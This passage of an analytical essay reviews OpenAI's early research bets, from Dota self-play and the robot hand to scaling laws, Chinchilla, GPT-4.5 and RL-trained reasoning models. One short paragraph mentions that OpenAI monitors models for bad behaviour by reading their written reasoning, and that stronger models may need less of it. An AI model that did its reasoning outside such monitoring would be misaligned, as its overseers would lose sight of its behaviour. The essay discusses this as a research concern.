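The restrictions on the game matter more. OpenAI Five could play with or against only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, which allows about five million match-ups between two teams of five, compared with some 22 quadrillion in the full game. OpenAI also removed a few items, wrote fixed rules for what each hero would buy, and gave the network about 16,000 numbers describing the game so that it did not have to learn to interpret images. The system also did not get "something out of nothing". Winning or losing after 45 minutes was too rare a signal, so the team used its own knowledge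 of the game to add rewards for things like collecting resources. Berner and colleagues found these rewards important for successful training.

OpenAI Five is strong evidence that self-play can find excellent strategies in a game that hides information and rewards plans lasting several minutes. When the researchers continued training a skilled version and gave more weight to distant rewards, it kept improving up to horizons of 6 to 12 minutes. They suggested that the same methods could solve any two-team contest that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies. Housework, conversation and most paid jobs don't meet that condition.

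### The robot hand

OpenAI's robot project also relied on simulation, because real robots are slow and break. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained neural networks entirely in simulation to control a five-fingered robot hand, which then had to turn a real cube. An ordinary program worked out the moves that would solve the puzzle, while the networks learned to track the cube and turn it without dropping it.

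A simulator always gets some things wrong, such as friction, the play in the joints or the lighting. A network trained in one simulator comes to depend on those errors and fails on the real hand. The researchers therefore kept varying the simulation, so that the real world would be just another variation. Their algorithm started with a single fixed version and widened the range of each property as the network learned to cope. The network also had a memory, and it seems to have used the first moments of each attempt to adjust to the hand it was controlling.

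A vision network trained without the variation misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees on real images, which made it useless there. With the variation, the errors were about 7 degrees in simulation and 8 degrees on real images. VentureBeat reported that training took 13,000 simulated years of experience, and that the hand could cope with a leather glove or with some of its fingers tied together.

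The success rates were much lower than viewers of the videos might expect. When sensors inside the cube reported the position of its faces, the best network completed half of a full scramble in 6 of 10 trials and a full scramble in 2 of 10. When the system used cameras alone, it completed half of a full scramble in 2 of 10 trials and a full scramble in none of 10. With so few trials, 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

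The robot hand's performance also depended heavily on its exact hardware, which matters for any claim to have solved robotics. In its previous project, OpenAI had trained a network to turn a plain block to requested positions, and it averaged about 19 successes before dropping the block. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same network on their updated hand, it averaged 4. A network trained with the newer method averaged 32.

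### The lesson about compute

The people who worked on Dota became convinced that compute mattered more than they had thought. In a February 2016 email, Sutskever told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that powerful ideas come from top people, and that massive computer clusters were worth having but "play a less important role". He added that computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell. But sixteen months later, he wrote in another email that 95 percent of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly.

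In May 2026, Brockman told the jury in Musk's case against OpenAI about the Dota project. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, he said that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that every week the team doubled the cores and the bot became twice as good. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he said. Zaremba had described the same surprise five years earlier in *What could make AI conscious?*, an interview on the Gradient Dissent podcast. He said that some people at OpenAI had suspected RL was a dead end, and that existing methods then turned out to work extremely well at a large enough scale.

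The general lesson is well supported, because Sutskever reported in June 2017, while the work was going on, that adding compute improved the bot. Brockman's neat doubling is less reliable. Berner and colleagues hoped that twice the compute would halve training time, but in their tests a batch of data eight times larger made early training only about 2.5 times faster, though they suspected the gain would be larger later on. Progress also came from new ideas and from fixing gaps in what the bot had seen, as Brockman said in 2017. After the champions' match, the team trained a new version, called Rerun, using the final design from the start. It used a fifth of the compute and beat OpenAI Five in more than 98 percent of games, so much of the original compute had gone into finding that design.

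Dota was also a special case because more compute produced more practice games, so the system never ran short of data. For a robot, more compute produces more simulated experience but no more real-world experience, and a language model needs a great deal of text to make good use of more compute. So the lesson OpenAI took from Dota carried over only to domains with plenty of data.

Sutskever also argued in July 2017 that AI breakthroughs come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas if they have to wait longer. This did not hold for his own project, OpenAI Five, which took 180 days to train.

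### Why OpenAI stopped

OpenAI ended the Dota project in 2019, soon after beating the champions. It had always treated the game as a test of its methods, and they had worked. It began closing the robotics team in October 2020, but the closure became public only in July 2021, when Zaremba mentioned it on the podcast.

Zaremba's main reason was a lack of data. When OpenAI started in robotics, he said, the team thought it could go very far with reinforcement learning and data the system generated itself. He had since come to believe that pre-training gives a model "100X cheaper IQ points", but there was no collection of robot experience comparable to the text on the internet. He still believed in the team's approach and would have continued if OpenAI had been a robotics company. He also thought robots might need models that understood video, which took far more compute than text.

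OpenAI's spokesperson gave a slightly different reason in VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, saying that RL from human feedback (training on people's ratings of a model's answers) was producing faster progress. VentureBeat suspected that money was also a factor, since robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun to sell access to its language model GPT-3. These explanations are compatible. But Bob McGrew, who worked on the robot hand and later became OpenAI's head of research, said the project never had a commercial motive and was a demonstration of what machine learning could do. OpenAI has since restarted a robotics group, according to The Robot Report.

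### The emails, forecast by forecast

Sutskever's emails of 12 June and 12 July 2017 contain ten forecasts that an outsider can check. Each forecast's deadline runs from the date of its email.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome at the deadline | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one-against-one Dota 2 | July 2017 | Nearly: the bot beat a strong test player, but odd play could beat it | Done in August 2017, a month late |
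| A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or spins a pair of balls | December 2017 | No | Cube solved in October 2019, in 2 of 10 trials |
| OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | End of August 2017 | No | Unsolved |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | No | Unsolved, though robots do some factory work |
| AI proves a long-unproven theorem | July 2020 | Not by machine learning | Done many times |
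| AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | No | Done |
| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Partly | Done, and some have passed |
| Deep learning hardware gets ten times faster each year | 2021 or 2022 | No, nowhere near | Still far slower |
| Researchers find the algorithm for AGI in a competitive simulation with many agents | 2023 to 2025 | No | No |
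| AGI for less than $10 billion of hardware | None | Not applicable | Very probably wrong |

The Dota forecast was the best of the ten. It concerned a project already under way, with a simulator and a clear score. The forecast about the hand also concerned OpenAI's own work, but success came 22 months late and depended on a cube with sensors inside it.

The forecast about adversarial examples turned out worst, considering its short deadline. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often so slightly that a person would not notice, to make a neural network give the wrong answer. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's defence was "starting to work" on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and gave the team seven weeks to finish it. The following year, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and broke six completely and one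 partially. Defences in this field have repeatedly worked only until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

The robotics forecast is the only one of the four for 2020 that has still not come true. OpenAI decided to give up robotics research three months after the date by which Sutskever had expected robotics to be solved. Robots have improved greatly since then, but for a different reason than OpenAI expected. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, McGrew said that OpenAI had spent years teaching a robot one task, whereas a company such as Physical Intelligence could now get robots to fold laundry, handle cardboard and pack egg crates within months. He credited language models, which let people describe a task in words, and the strong vision systems that come with them.

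The best current results are still far from "completely solved". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. But a chore has many steps. If a robot succeeds at each of 20 steps 96 percent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it finishes the whole chore 44 percent of the time. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best of them succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. A robot that does basic housework, OpenAI's goal in 2016, is not yet an ordinary product.

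The forecasts about theorems, programming and chatbots all came true late. The one about theorems was loosely worded, since a conventional theorem-proving program had already settled the Robbins conjecture, a question from the 1930s, in 1996. Sutskever presumably meant systems that learn, which didn't reach that level until the mid-2020s. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991. In programming contests, DeepMind's AlphaCode was only about as good as the average competitor in 2022, two years after the deadline. In 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university contest, which no human team managed that year.

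Chatbots arrived closest to the deadline. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to developers in June 2020, and Zaremba said the following year that it could hold a conversation but that nobody knew how to keep it from offending people or going off track. That makes it a fairly convincing chatbot, and Sutskever was also right that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by the deadline.

All three successes came from models that begin by learning from human writing, which does not fit the original plan well. The 2020 forecast that depended most directly on OpenAI's bet on robots that learn in simulation is the one that failed. Sutskever therefore predicted what AI would be able to do more accurately than how it would learn to do it.

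His less confident email of February 2016 was surprisingly accurate. It listed the problems AI still had to solve, including unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), transferring skills between tasks, and language, at which he said OpenAI was doing "pretty badly". Pre-training on text turned out to be a large part of the solution to all three.

### The four tests

OpenAI was right that RL would matter and probably right that robots would benefit from simulated practice, since its own vision network failed without varied simulation. The case for competitive self-play is much weaker. The leading models practice on large collections of problems whose answers a computer can check, and there is no public evidence that any of them would be worse without experience in multi-agent contests. Dota probably helped mainly in indirect ways. It taught engineers to run very large training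 jobs, and OpenAI also used its training system, Rapid, for the robot hand. It also persuaded the founders to raise a lot more money. According to Miller (2026), Brockman testified that the 2017 win strengthened Musk's support for turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

Simulated worlds were not sufficient. Sutskever knew in July 2017 that several ideas were missing, including how a system could use what it learned about one thing to learn another, and he expected researchers to find them once their experiments were large enough. OpenAI's researchers did not find them in its simulations. OpenAI Five could not have played another game, and the robot hand could not have picked up a cup. OpenAI abandoned the 2017 plan after three years, long before it had the compute that Sutskever thought necessary, so the plan was never fully tested. The lab chose to spend its compute on the method that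 was producing more general abilities for less money.

OpenAI's 2017 forecasts were poor on timing, and they were worse the further they were from projects that OpenAI controlled. The Dota team had already had trouble predicting its own progress. It first set dated goals, such as beating a particular player by a particular week, and kept missing them. Brockman said these goals were useless for managing the work, because nobody could have done anything differently to meet the ones the team missed. The team switched to listing the ideas it would try by the next week. Even in the days before The International, its members' estimates of their chances swung between hopeless and certain.

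OpenAI's forecast of when AGI would arrive depended on how fast hardware improved. Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, a total gain of 10,000 to 100,000 times. In 2017, Nvidia's leading chip could do roughly 125 trillion low-precision training calculations per second. Its leading chip of 2022 could do about 1,000 trillion, an eightfold gain.

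The cost forecast failed for the same reason. Genewein and colleagues estimate that total effective compute did grow about as fast as Sutskever expected, but most of the growth came from better algorithms and higher spending. He had also expected spending to rise exponentially, from a base of 600 chips, but still forecast a final cost of less than $10 billion.

OpenAI's yearly spending on compute rose from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Brockman's testimony in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The $50 billion is not directly comparable to Sutskever's figure, because it includes the cost of serving customers, while his was for the hardware needed to build AGI. But even if a fifth of the money went to research, OpenAI would be spending his entire budget every year. A source told Reuters in February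 2026 that the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion in total through 2030.

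## Did the bet on scaling language models hold up?

When Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that self-play was a key path to AGI, OpenAI had already published the first step towards the method that replaced it. That April, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever had described a language model that learned to recognise sentiment without being taught to. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) lists this work with self-play and robotics as the projects that convinced the lab, around 2017, that more compute kept bringing better results. He calls the language work the most notable of them "in retrospect".

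### From a sentiment neuron to GPT-3

Radford's model trained for a month on four graphics chips, learning to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. Knowing whether the writer liked the product makes it easier to predict how a review continues, so the network had learned to keep track of that. A simple classifier that used the network's internal activity scored 91.8 percent on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, while the best earlier system scored 90.2 percent.

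In June 2018 OpenAI repeated the idea with a transformer. The older network processed text in order and compressed it into one running summary, but a transformer can directly use any earlier word in its input. The new model, GPT-1, had 117 million weights and was trained on about 7,000 unpublished books. OpenAI then fine-tuned it, training it briefly on labelled examples of each task, and it set new records on 9 of the 12 tests they tried. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then and now runs Anthropic, said this result convinced him. A model that had learned to predict text was "halfway to everywhere", he told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, a 2023 interview.

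GPT-2 (February 2019) had 1.5 billion weights and learned from eight million web pages. It could attempt tasks without fine-tuning. For example, researchers got it to summarise an article by adding "TL;DR:" at the end and letting the model continue. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article, so GPT-2 was promising but not yet a useful tool. Amodei thinks the wider range of text let it attempt these tasks, because models that had learned from a narrow collection did not generalise well to other kinds of writing.

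GPT-3 (May 2020) had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, although nobody had trained it to do arithmetic. A version with 13 billion weights added them correctly about half the time.

### The Big Blob of Compute and "The Bitter Lesson"

Amodei had come to believe in scale through speech recognition. At the Chinese company Baidu, his job was to build the best system he could, and he found that more layers, more data and longer training improved it very consistently. He assumed this was specific to speech until he saw the same pattern in Dota, robotics and language.

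He then wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which outsiders know only from his later accounts. He gave the fullest account to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis was that clever new techniques matter little and only a few things matter much. He thinks he listed seven: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions (normalisation and conditioning) that keep the numbers inside the network stable. Predicting the next word is one objective that scales, and he says pursuing a goal through RL is another.

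Amodei dates his hypothesis to 2017, but he also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, which would make it mid-2018. The date matters because the prediction would be bolder if he made it before GPT-1. It is also unclear how confident he was at the time. He told Patel that when he first saw scaling in language models, in 2019, he thought there was about a 50 percent chance that it would lead to general intelligence.

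Amodei calls his hypothesis "basically the same" as that of "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. Sutton argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods using growing compute end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers had tried to encode what experts knew, but search or learning on faster machines eventually worked better.

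The two men agree that more compute matters more than clever methods, but they disagree about data. Sutton ended "The Bitter Lesson" by asking for systems that can make discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered". Language models are first trained on what people have written, which is arguably what he warned against. Patel, who interviewed both men, describes Sutton as unconvinced by language models. The essay therefore supports using more compute in general, but only weakly supports using it to predict text.

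### What ten times the compute buys

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that always gave the right token a 10% probability would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

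In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text. The loss L fell smoothly as the number of weights N, the amount of data D or the compute C increased, provided that the other quantities were not holding the model back:

L ∝ N^−0.076, L ∝ D^−0.095, L ∝ C^−0.050

The GPT-3 team refitted the compute law to its own models and got L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, where L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, nearly five times as much as OpenAI Five. The formula gives GPT-3 a predicted loss of 1.73. Ten times the compute would multiply that loss by 10^−0.048, or 0.895, and reduce it to 1.55. A loss of 1.73 is equivalent to choosing between 5.7 equally likely tokens on average, and a loss of 1.55 to choosing between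 4.7.

So ten times the compute removes about a tenth of the error. By the same formula, halving the error would take about 1.9 million times the compute. These improvements look very small for the compute they require, so the bet made sense only if small reductions in error bring large gains in ability.

The best contemporary argument that small reductions in a language model's prediction error can reflect important gains in ability came from Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) pointed out that easy patterns such as spelling account for most of the early improvement, so the remaining error comes from harder things. If a sentence says that Janelle likes ice cream and the next word is a pronoun, a model that always picks "she" has an average error less than 0.02 bits per character lower than one that guesses between "he" and "she". Any reader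 would notice the difference, but it barely changes the average error. Keeping track of who is alive, or whether an argument follows, changes it even less.

This argument explains why a perfect predictor of text would have to understand a great deal, but it does not show that training will ever produce one. Gwern admitted that he had not found it convincing before GPT-3, because the text or compute needed might have been far beyond reach.

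Gwern also overstated the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by mixing units. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that the error had halved. But the first figure is in bits and the second is in natural-log units. In the same units as GPT-3's, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the loss fell by only about a quarter, and the two models were tested on different text. He projected a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, a further fall of 28 percent. He expected this step to be smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but the two falls are about the same in percentage terms.

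Scaling laws let labs forecast a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text, but nobody could say what a given loss would let a model do. Amodei told Patel that the loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures, while it is very hard to predict when abilities such as arithmetic and programming will emerge. He compared this to the weather, where averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

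### Chinchilla changes the recipe

Kaplan and colleagues advised labs to use extra compute mostly for bigger models. By their formulas, a lab with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times the weights and only 1.9 times the text. GPT-3 followed this pattern. It had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per weight.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (March 2022), Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and concluded that the number of weights and the amount of training text should grow equally fast, so ten times the compute should go into about 3.2 times as much of each. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to that team adjusting the learning rate on a schedule that did not fit the length of each training run.

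DeepMind tested the recipe on a new model, Chinchilla, using about the same compute as for its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had a quarter of the weights and was trained on almost five times as much text. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

Labs had therefore been wasting a lot of money on models that were too big for their training text. The principle still held, because the loss fell predictably with compute, and faster when the compute was divided better between model size and training text. Hoffmann's formula also included a minimum loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict another person's next word with certainty. Text became a bigger constraint, because each hundredfold increase in compute would now need ten times as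 much text instead of about 3.5 times.

### A minority bet in 2020

People who wrote about scaling at the time saw it as peculiar to OpenAI, though it can look inevitable now. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), reported from inside the lab and published in MIT Technology Review that February, described two main theories of how to reach AGI. In one, the necessary techniques already existed and the task was to scale and assemble them. In the other, deep learning would not be enough and the field needed an entirely new paradigm. According to the article, most researchers were somewhere in between, while OpenAI was almost entirely on the side of scaling.

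OpenAI was less united about what to scale. Amodei, then its research director, described the work to Hao as a portfolio of bets. The language team thought a system could learn a great deal about the world from text alone, while the robotics team thought intelligence needs a body. Amodei said some people at OpenAI had been sceptical about the pure language approach until GPT-2. Years later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he recalled that the leadership had broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis but many people inside and outside the lab had not.

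Gwern, writing from outside the labs, thought DeepMind held a weaker version of the scaling hypothesis, in which researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of the brain's work before scaling it. In his view, Google Brain was too practical to spend so much on something so speculative, and OpenAI was making "a startup-like bet" because it could never beat DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. As evidence, he noted that 152 days after GPT-3's announcement, no other lab had come near its size. The largest comparable model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion weights.

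Gwern's reading of DeepMind fits its papers from those years and Hassabis's later admission that the success of language models had surprised him. Gwern was also right about the technology, but he overestimated how stubborn its doubters would be. He thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". DeepMind announced Gopher fourteen months after he made that size comparison, and Google followed in 2022 with PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights.

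### Did pre-training slow down?

Altman still backed the bet on scaling in November 2024. He had written that September that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", and Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?* reports that he now told the investor Garry Tan that "we basically know what to go do". The same month, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees thought it was not reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Altman replied publicly that "there is no wall".

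OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The launch page compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, the company's standard model, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
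| Paid freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, so pre-training was still working. But o3-mini, a much smaller model, easily beat GPT-4.5 on mathematics and bug fixing. GPT-4.5 was also very expensive to run. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its developer service that July.

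The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is roughly what one would expect if the scaling law held. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at about ten times. Under the GPT-3 formula, a seventyfold increase cuts the loss by 18 percent and a tenfold increase cuts it by 10 percent. People who expected another jump like the one to GPT-4 were expecting far more than a tenfold increase would produce.

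By then, labs could also get larger gains by using a small amount of compute for RL instead, as the next section explains. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024 to found a rival lab, gave a deeper reason for a slowdown in a conference talk that December. He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that pre-training as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. Meta's Llama 3 (2024) learned from about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion, or 20 times as much. If training text grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, that stock would last through a 400-fold increase in compute. The limit is real, but in 2024 it was still some way off, and it holds only if labs find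 no other data.

By November 2025 Sutskever was saying that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", as quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His dates are loose, since a year earlier he had told Reuters that the age of scaling was the 2010s. His lab also has far less compute than OpenAI or Google, so he would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale. He told Patel that a model a hundred times larger would certainly be different but would not transform everything, so he was not arguing that bigger models would stop improving.

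### What the new pre-training runs showed

Amodei replied in February 2026, telling Patel that pre-training was "continuing to give us gains" and that RL now showed the same regular improvement with longer training. His company depends on investors believing this, so his word alone is weak evidence.

OpenAI was then finishing a new pre-trained model with the code name Spud. Brockman told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that it contained perhaps two years' worth of research. If so, the company had kept working on pre-training even while its public successes came from RL. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from Astra's scores (98 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test, for example) how much pre-training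 contributed.

OpenAI published measurements of how well its base models, the models as they stand after pre-training, predict code that was kept out of their training data. The series runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) cites the results as evidence from inside a closed lab that pre-training has not plateaued, and this reading is probably right. But the measurements are ordered by date, not by training compute, so better data and algorithms may account for part of the improvement. They also cover only code, which is probably the kind of text that labs have worked hardest on.

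Pachocki writes that better pre-training has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they do not write out any reasoning. He mentions this as a problem, since OpenAI watches for bad behaviour by reading their written reasoning. Because the finding is unwelcome to OpenAI, it is more believable than a claim on a launch page.

The claim that pre-training had hit a wall in 2024 was therefore wrong. For a while, though, an extra dollar spent on pre-training improved models less than one spent on reinforcement learning, and a lab deciding how to use its next chips could reasonably treat that as a slowdown.

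### Is scaling enough?

None of this shows that scale will be sufficient for AGI, though Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models could go now had a definite answer: "it is going to go to AGI". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported OpenAI's position at the September launch that Astra probably marked the onset of AGI as defined in its Charter. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, thought the benchmarks showed many of the usual weaknesses alongside the strengths.

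Hassabis is somewhat less sure than Brockman. He puts the chance that AGI still needs one or two big ideas at about 50 percent, according to Transformer, but he also thinks existing techniques might get there with some further innovation. OpenAI itself seems to be hedging, as it has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new designs. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects language models as a route to human-level AI.

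In an October 2025 lecture, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the whole effort as "literally a trillion dollar bet" on systems that are "deeply flawed imitators", R&D World reports. Imitation was a fair description of what GPT-3 had learned to do, but it poorly describes models that have since proved theorems no human had proved. Because those models also went through a great deal of RL, they are stronger evidence against Marcus's view than against doubts that pre-training alone would be enough.

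A more interesting doubt is that the models need far more experience than people do. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day meets about 220 million words in twenty years. GPT-3's training text was roughly a thousand times longer, and later models have learned from far more. Patel suggested to Amodei, in a version of Sutton's objection, that labs may be scaling the wrong thing, because models that learned the way people do would not need the special practice environments that labs build to teach them Excel or a web browser.

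Amodei conceded that there was "a genuine puzzle" but guessed that it would not matter. He compared pre-training to something between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts from random weights and a brain does not. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from whatever is in its input. He added that the practice environments, like the web pages used to train GPT-2, are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, not to teach every skill separately.

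This answer is coherent but does not settle whether such generalisation extends to everything that matters. Amodei said his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a Mars mission or writing a novel. DeepMind's work on Go had not exposed this weakness, because every game ended with a clear winner.

### The four tests

Scaling language models was the period's most successful bet on which direction to pursue. Every leading model starts with pre-training, and OpenAI's measurements suggest that better pre-training still makes the finished models better. The rival idea, that a system could learn without human data, has not produced a comparable model. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, which will try to build one but has no product yet.

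If the bet was that scaling up pre-training would be enough, it did not hold up, and this was clear before anyone reported a slowdown. In 2022 OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained with RL from human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For following instructions, the feedback helped more than a hundredfold increase in size. Mathematics and long programming tasks also needed RL.

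The broad hypothesis has survived much better. Amodei's list already included RL as an objective that scales, and Pachocki sees new algorithms largely as discoveries along the path of scaling. But a theory is hard to refute if every new method counts as scaling once it uses a lot of compute. In 2023 Amodei did say it would count against the theory if a much bigger model was no better, whatever architecture the lab tried. GPT-4.5 was better, so it did not meet that condition. An honest version of the sufficiency claim would name in advance the abilities that existing methods will reach, and the labs have mostly avoided doing so.

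Timing is harder to assess, because neither the scaling laws nor the Big Blob document, as Amodei describes it, gave a date for AGI. Hao reported that OpenAI's staff voted every year on when it would arrive, and that in 2020 half of them thought it likely within 15 years, or by 2035. The scaling laws predicted well how the loss would fall, but not when any particular ability would appear. Amodei misjudged the order of events. He told Patel that after seeing GPT-3 he thought it had grasped the essence of language, and that adding as much RL as pre-training might be the better way forward. The leading labs instead spent the next four years mostly on scale, which kept improving their models.

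The advocates of scaling were more realistic about cost than Sutskever had been in his 2017 email. Amodei recalls that his group was measuring trends in models that cost $1,000 to train and forecast that the trends would continue for models costing up to $10 billion. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and expected models with trillions of weights to cost between $10 million and $100 million. Altman later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

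OpenAI had also measured how much compute and better algorithms were contributing to progress. By 2020 the largest training runs used 300,000 times as much compute as in 2012, while better algorithms had made training 25 times more efficient at the same tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. Together with the scaling law, these figures implied that each step would cost about ten times more than the last. The early forecasts covered the cost of running a model for millions of users in much less detail, and that cost made GPT-4.5 very hard to sell.

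## Was the early faith in reinforcement learning wrong, or too early?

While the labs scaled up language models, RL's role shrank to making chatbots helpful and polite in the eyes of human raters. RL became a main source of new abilities again in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model on sale. OpenAI used RL to make o1 good at writing a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

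OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares GPT-4o and o1 on AIME, a 15-question exam that helps select the American mathematics olympiad team. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83 percent, and picking from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring program raised it to 93 percent. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 at the 89th.

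Ilge Akkaya, first author of the paper on OpenAI's robot hand, was a member of the o1 team. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with Akkaya and two colleagues, presents o1 as the most general combination so far of language models and AlphaGo-style RL.

### How the second stage works

OpenAI did not publish its training method. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, described a similar method in enough detail for others to copy.

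DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It gave this model questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check, and had it write 16 attempts at each one. A program then scored every attempt. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for following the required layout, and none of it depended on whether the reasoning was any good. Training made the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to a number called the advantage:

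A = (r − mean reward of the 16 attempts) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, for simplicity, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Sutskever's chess beginner, who loses every game to the world champion, has the same problem.

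DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. That is roughly the number of games AlphaGo Zero played against itself in three days. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers got longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Much of the rise in "wait" came after round 8,000, and the engineers doubled the maximum answer length at round 8,200, which may partly explain the increase.

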